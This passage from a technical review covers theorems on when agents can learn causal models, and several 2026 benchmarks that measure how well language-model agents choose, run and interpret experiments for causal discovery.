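The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce such an agent. Suppose that an agent has learned only from the pooled table and then hears that someone will set X2 at random. The rules perform as follows:

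| Rule | Accuracy in story A | Accuracy in story B |
|---|---|---|
| Follow X1 | 75% | 75% |
| Follow X2 | 50% | 85% |

Always following X1 gives a regret of 10 points in story B, and always following X2 gives 25 points in story A. The best compromise is to follow X1 in about 71% of conflicts, which gives a regret of about 7 points in either story. No rule can guarantee a lower regret, however large the network or the pooled dataset. Richens and Everitt make the more general point that an agent can't learn a causal model, or generalise in this way, if its training data don't identify the model.

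An agent whose inductive bias favours X1 would be right in story A, but only by luck.

Unlabelled data from the new environment can help if the agent knows what changed. Suppose an intervention raises the share of ones in X1 from 50% to 90%. In story A, the share of ones in X2 rises to 64%, while in story B it stays at 50%. The agent can therefore use X2 to tell which story is correct, but only if it knows that the intervention was on X1 alone.

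The theorem also concerns a very large set of changes. An agent that faces only a few of them may need much less causal knowledge. For example, if X2's relation to the label never changes in deployment, an agent that follows X2 does well in both stories.

A sequel considers agents whose actions do affect their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that pursue sequences of up to n subgoals and can observe everything in the environment. Each agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that the agent's choices determine the probability P of each transition, meaning the chance that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

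√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a transition has probability one half, the choices of a perfect agent that can pursue 51 subgoals reveal that probability to within 10 percentage points. An agent that pursues only immediate goals may make choices that reveal nothing about these probabilities.

Transition probabilities describe the effects of the agent's actions, but they may not reveal the causal relationships between variables that change at the same time. If the agent has an action that sets X2, the probabilities show whether the label changes in response, which distinguishes story B from story A. If no action affects either feature or the label, the probabilities can be the same in both stories. The agent could then perform perfectly on every goal without knowing which feature causes the label, and fail when X2's behaviour changes. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to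 new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

Researchers tested the sequel's result in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. They recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But the agents had learned from records of random actions, so their training data were experimental. The test doesn't show that agents could learn as much from passive logs.

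## How well language-model agents choose and use experiments

Reading about past experiments might teach a language model how to find out which of two causal explanations is true of a new system, although the reading can't itself settle the question.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to imitate an expert on many causal systems, each with five variables and its own graph. The expert first set every variable in turn, then used the results to choose the action that would raise a particular variable the most. Setting every variable in turn is a fixed routine, so it is easy to copy. An agent that does this on a new system gets the interventional data it needs, even though it was trained only on records of the expert's actions.

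In the training systems, variable D never affected variable E, directly or indirectly, but in the test systems the strongest influence on E ran through D. The agent still earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than simpler rules did, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. It had to intervene on the new systems to do this, since observing them was not enough. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the agent learned to experiment on only those five, even in combinations it had never seen.

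The agent could also see the results of the experiments that the expert's choices depended on, so Ortega and colleagues' warning about experts with private knowledge does not apply here.

In a harder task, the agent had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. Training the agent to predict explanations of the results made this easier to learn. Explanations helped even when the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so that the examples didn't show which feature mattered. Agents trained with explanations about shape or texture later chose objects by that feature. This is consistent with the impossibility results, because the explanations supplied information that the observations lacked.

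Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. After four worked examples, it could find the relevant feature even when that feature had not been relevant in any of them, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

These results depend on records in which an expert intervenes. Lampinen and colleagues add that their graphs were small and had no loops, that few experiments were possible, and that the network had a separate input and output for each variable. They expect that agents that also learn by acting will develop more robust strategies.

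### Scores with and without interventions

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tests how well language models recover a causal graph by experiment. The systems have four to seven variables, linear effects, Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes. An agent first receives 15 to 50 passive samples, then intervenes by setting one variable at a time to a chosen value. It is allowed the minimum number of interventions that would determine the graph, plus up to two more.

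The score is the F1 for arrows, which combines the share of the agent's arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows it finds. The classical method runs the PC algorithm, then repeatedly intervenes on the variable with the most undirected links.

| Method | Passive data only | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| PC, then greedy interventions | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
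| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| Random graph | 23.6% | 23.6% |

PC's passive score is low because it leaves many links undirected, whereas the language models often guess. Interventions tripled the classical method's score but didn't help either language model.

Deb and colleagues call their results a calibration report, not a verdict on language models. Random guessing does well because the graphs have so many links, and its score fell to 16.9% in a trial with sparser graphs. Deb and colleagues used only eight graphs at each of six difficulty levels and one prompt design per model. The data also satisfied the assumptions of the PC algorithm, which real data may not satisfy.

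*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models in October 2026, including newer, stronger ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each agent has to repair a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has dropped. The agent has about 25 controls and 15 experiments, each on 400 units. The controls have realistic names and units of measurement, but their causal roles are assigned at random, so the agent can't rely on what it has read about greenhouses.

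A fix counts as working if it achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement. GPT-6 Astra recommended a working fix in 53% of cases, averaged over three runs. A simple program that ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tests them did so in 51%.

The next table shows how far the agents got in their first run on 54 systems. A lever is a control that acts on the real cause of the problem.

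| Model | Tested a lever on its own | Also tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 59% | 15% | 15% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
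| All twelve models | 55% | 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% |

An agent can fail in such a task by choosing uninformative experiments, by misreading the results or by settling on an answer too early.

### Choosing uninformative experiments

The usual measure of an experiment's value is its expected information gain, the amount it should reduce uncertainty on average. Suppose stories A, B and C are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1.58 bits. With enough trials, setting the label removes all of it. Setting X2 removes 0.92 bits on average because it can't distinguish A from C, and collecting more passive records removes none.

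Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, compared people and models on a task where the choice of tests matters. Two of four objects control whether a machine lights up. Under an OR rule either object is enough, while under an AND rule both must be on the machine. The solver chooses which objects to test, then names the two objects and the rule.

Testing each object alone solves the OR version in four tests. Under the AND rule, the machine fails in all four of these tests, so every AND rule with two or more objects remains possible. Starting with all four objects and removing one at a time works better there, because the machine then fails only when one of the two causes is missing.

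| Solver | Fully correct, AND rule | Fully correct, OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| People | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

Samiei and colleagues say that even strong models generally did worse than the top people, but the researchers selected those people for their perfect scores. GPT-5 did better than the average adult and used slightly fewer tests in successful AND trials (10.4 compared with 11.2).

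Two other groups of people did not control the evidence they saw. Observers only watched another person's tests, while proposers suggested tests but saw the results of someone else's. Under the AND rule, 69% of the people who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of observers and 12% of proposers. The models always ran their own tests, so this experiment can't measure whether they gain from choosing them, although Samiei and colleagues conclude that they do not consistently gain.

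In ACED, most of the open-weight models tested a lever on its own in fewer than half of the systems. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 59%, but often moved the lever the wrong way. Passive correlations can suggest the wrong direction in these systems, so an agent that trusts them will waste experiments. The two GPT-6 models rarely had this problem. Their failed answers usually lacked a second control or the right dose.

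*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar lack of variety in a game about designing drones. An agent has 200 drones and up to ten test flights to find a design that survives, and it can adjust the protection of seven components. In 74% of 504 sessions, the agent tried at most two values for at least one component. This limits what the agent can learn about that component, though it isn't always a mistake, since ten flights are too few to vary everything.

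Explicitly calculating expected information gain can help agents choose experiments. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), a model simulated the outcomes of possible biology experiments, and a program picked the one with the highest expected gain. The first experiment chosen this way gave about 2.5 times as much information as the first choice of the best prompted model. Over a longer series, though, the method only slightly outperformed a prompted Claude Opus 5. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) instead trains a model with a reward that includes information gain.

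### Misreading the results

Experimental results in Deb and colleagues' benchmark were often easy to interpret. If X directly causes Y with strength 1 and the agent sets X three units above its average, Y's average rises by 3. With 15 samples and noise of variance 1, the standard error of Y's average is only about 0.26, or somewhat more if Y has other causes. If Y causes X instead, Y's average doesn't change. The classical method used this comparison, and 67% of its arrows were right, compared with 35% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 36% for GPT-5.4 and about 29% for arrows drawn at random.

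Giving the models tools for computing correlations and testing independence didn't help. Sonnet's score fell from 31.7% to 28.0% and GPT-5.4's from 22.9% to 18.8%. The models ran more statistical tests but made fewer interventions and drew fewer arrows.

The way an agent obtains its results can make them misleading. In one family of CausalGame scenarios, a working antenna emits signals that help enemies find the drone. Drones with broken antennas are therefore more likely to return, and the agent sees damage only on drones that return. It may conclude that antennas need more protection, but protecting them makes the drones easier to find. When the researchers removed this selection bias, average survival rose from 63.8% to 72.5%.

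Running test flights did not give the agents an advantage on average. With selection bias, models that analysed the available data in a single turn reached 65.4%, slightly more than the agents that ran their own flights. The two conditions also differed in tools and instructions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of running flights. The best of the 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 68.0%, while the best possible designs achieve 78–85%. More reasoning computation made no consistent difference. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 66.8% at its standard setting and 65.4% at its highest.

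In about 10% of sessions in these antenna scenarios, agents tried a suitable setting but submitted a much worse one. Noise may explain some of these choices. If an agent divides its 200 drones equally among ten flights, a 70% survival rate measured on one flight has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

An agent can also predict well while misunderstanding the cause. In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents records of crystals and asked them to predict the frequency of a new one. In most conditions, the agents could also make imperfect interventions on a second crystal that followed the same equations.

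For systems with six variables, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting performed as follows:

| Data | Correct predictions | F1 for the causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| Passive records only | 92% | 0.47 |
| Passive records and interventions | 80% | 0.80 |

With interventions, the model understood the system better but predicted less accurately.

GPT-5-mini's predictions on four-variable systems improved from 48% to 90% correct when the researchers gave it a well-chosen series of interventions instead of letting it choose its own, but its causal graphs got worse. The model seems to have used the results to fit an equation for the frequency without working out how the other variables affect one another.

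Stronger models usually interpret experiments well when told what to compare. A second part of ACED includes questions such as whether one named variable affects another, and nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of these correctly with at least one agent design. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, almost never repaired a system in the first part. On the harder questions and decisions, models still misread results. According to a language model's annotations, about a third of the failed runs had already produced adequate evidence for the right answer.

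### Committing too early

In CausaLab, an agent working on a four-variable system can make up to 12 interventions. Successful and failed runs both left about half of these interventions unused, so stopping early doesn't by itself explain the failures. Successful agents mostly submitted equations that fitted their own data, while failed agents submitted equations that contradicted measurements they had already made.

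Yang and colleagues therefore added a step in which the agent checks its hypothesis against all its data before answering. On the four-variable systems, this raised the share of correct predictions from 48% to 60%. That is only six more correct answers on 50 systems, so part of the gain could be chance, but the check adds little work and needs no new experiments.

Some systems in ACED have two independent causes, and a working fix has to address both. No model repaired more than 6% of these. Agents rarely recommended a fix for each cause. They may have stopped looking after finding the first, or looked for the second and failed to find it.

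The number of experiments allowed limited at least one newer model. With 30 experiments instead of 15, Claude Opus 5.5 both repaired the system and explained the cause in 13 percentage points more cases. With eight, its rate of working fixes fell by 13 points, although that drop could be chance (p = 0.07).

### Moving part of the work outside the model

Some of these failures involve bookkeeping that ordinary software can do. In ACED's standard setting, an agent sees only its latest result and its own notes, but can run code on the stored data. When Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues showed agents the full history, GPT-6 Astra's rate of repairing and explaining a system rose from 41% to 56%. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate didn't change, but its results were unstable, ranging from 22% to 43% in three runs on the same systems.

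Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, let a program choose between several causal graphs proposed by a language model. The program picks a question to which the graphs imply different answers, such as whether Y would change if someone set X, and prompts the model with it. With an assumed error rate of 10%, the program multiplies a graph's weight by 0.9 when the graph implies the model's answer and by 0.1 when it doesn't. Two equally likely graphs then have probabilities of 90% and 10% after one answer, and about 99% and 1% after a second answer that favours the same graph.

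The justification for this design is a theorem about models that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. If two candidate answers have nearly identical features, such a model can give them very different scores only if its weights are very large. The theorem covers fine-tuning only under the assumption of lazy training, in which the network's features barely change. The limit need not apply to a network that learns new features during training, so the theorem doesn't show that fine-tuning must fail.

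The method raised GLM-5.1's F1 from 34.2 to 93.2 on Corr2Cause, a test in which the model reads a list of correlations and independences and decides whether a causal claim follows from them. This shows that the program helps with deduction from passive information. A second test, with up to 24 variables, is much weaker evidence because the right answer to all 18,000 questions is "no", so a program that always said "no" would get a perfect score.

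These "interventional agents" use a language model's answers instead of performing interventions, and the model bases its answers on the same text it had at the start. In the running example, that text would be the same for stories A and C, so the model can't determine whether setting X1 would change the label, which it does only in story A. Roy and Parbhoo prove that their method finds the true graph if the model's answers are right more than half the time, but across these two stories the model can't do better than half. The program could still be useful if it received real experimental results instead of the model's answers.
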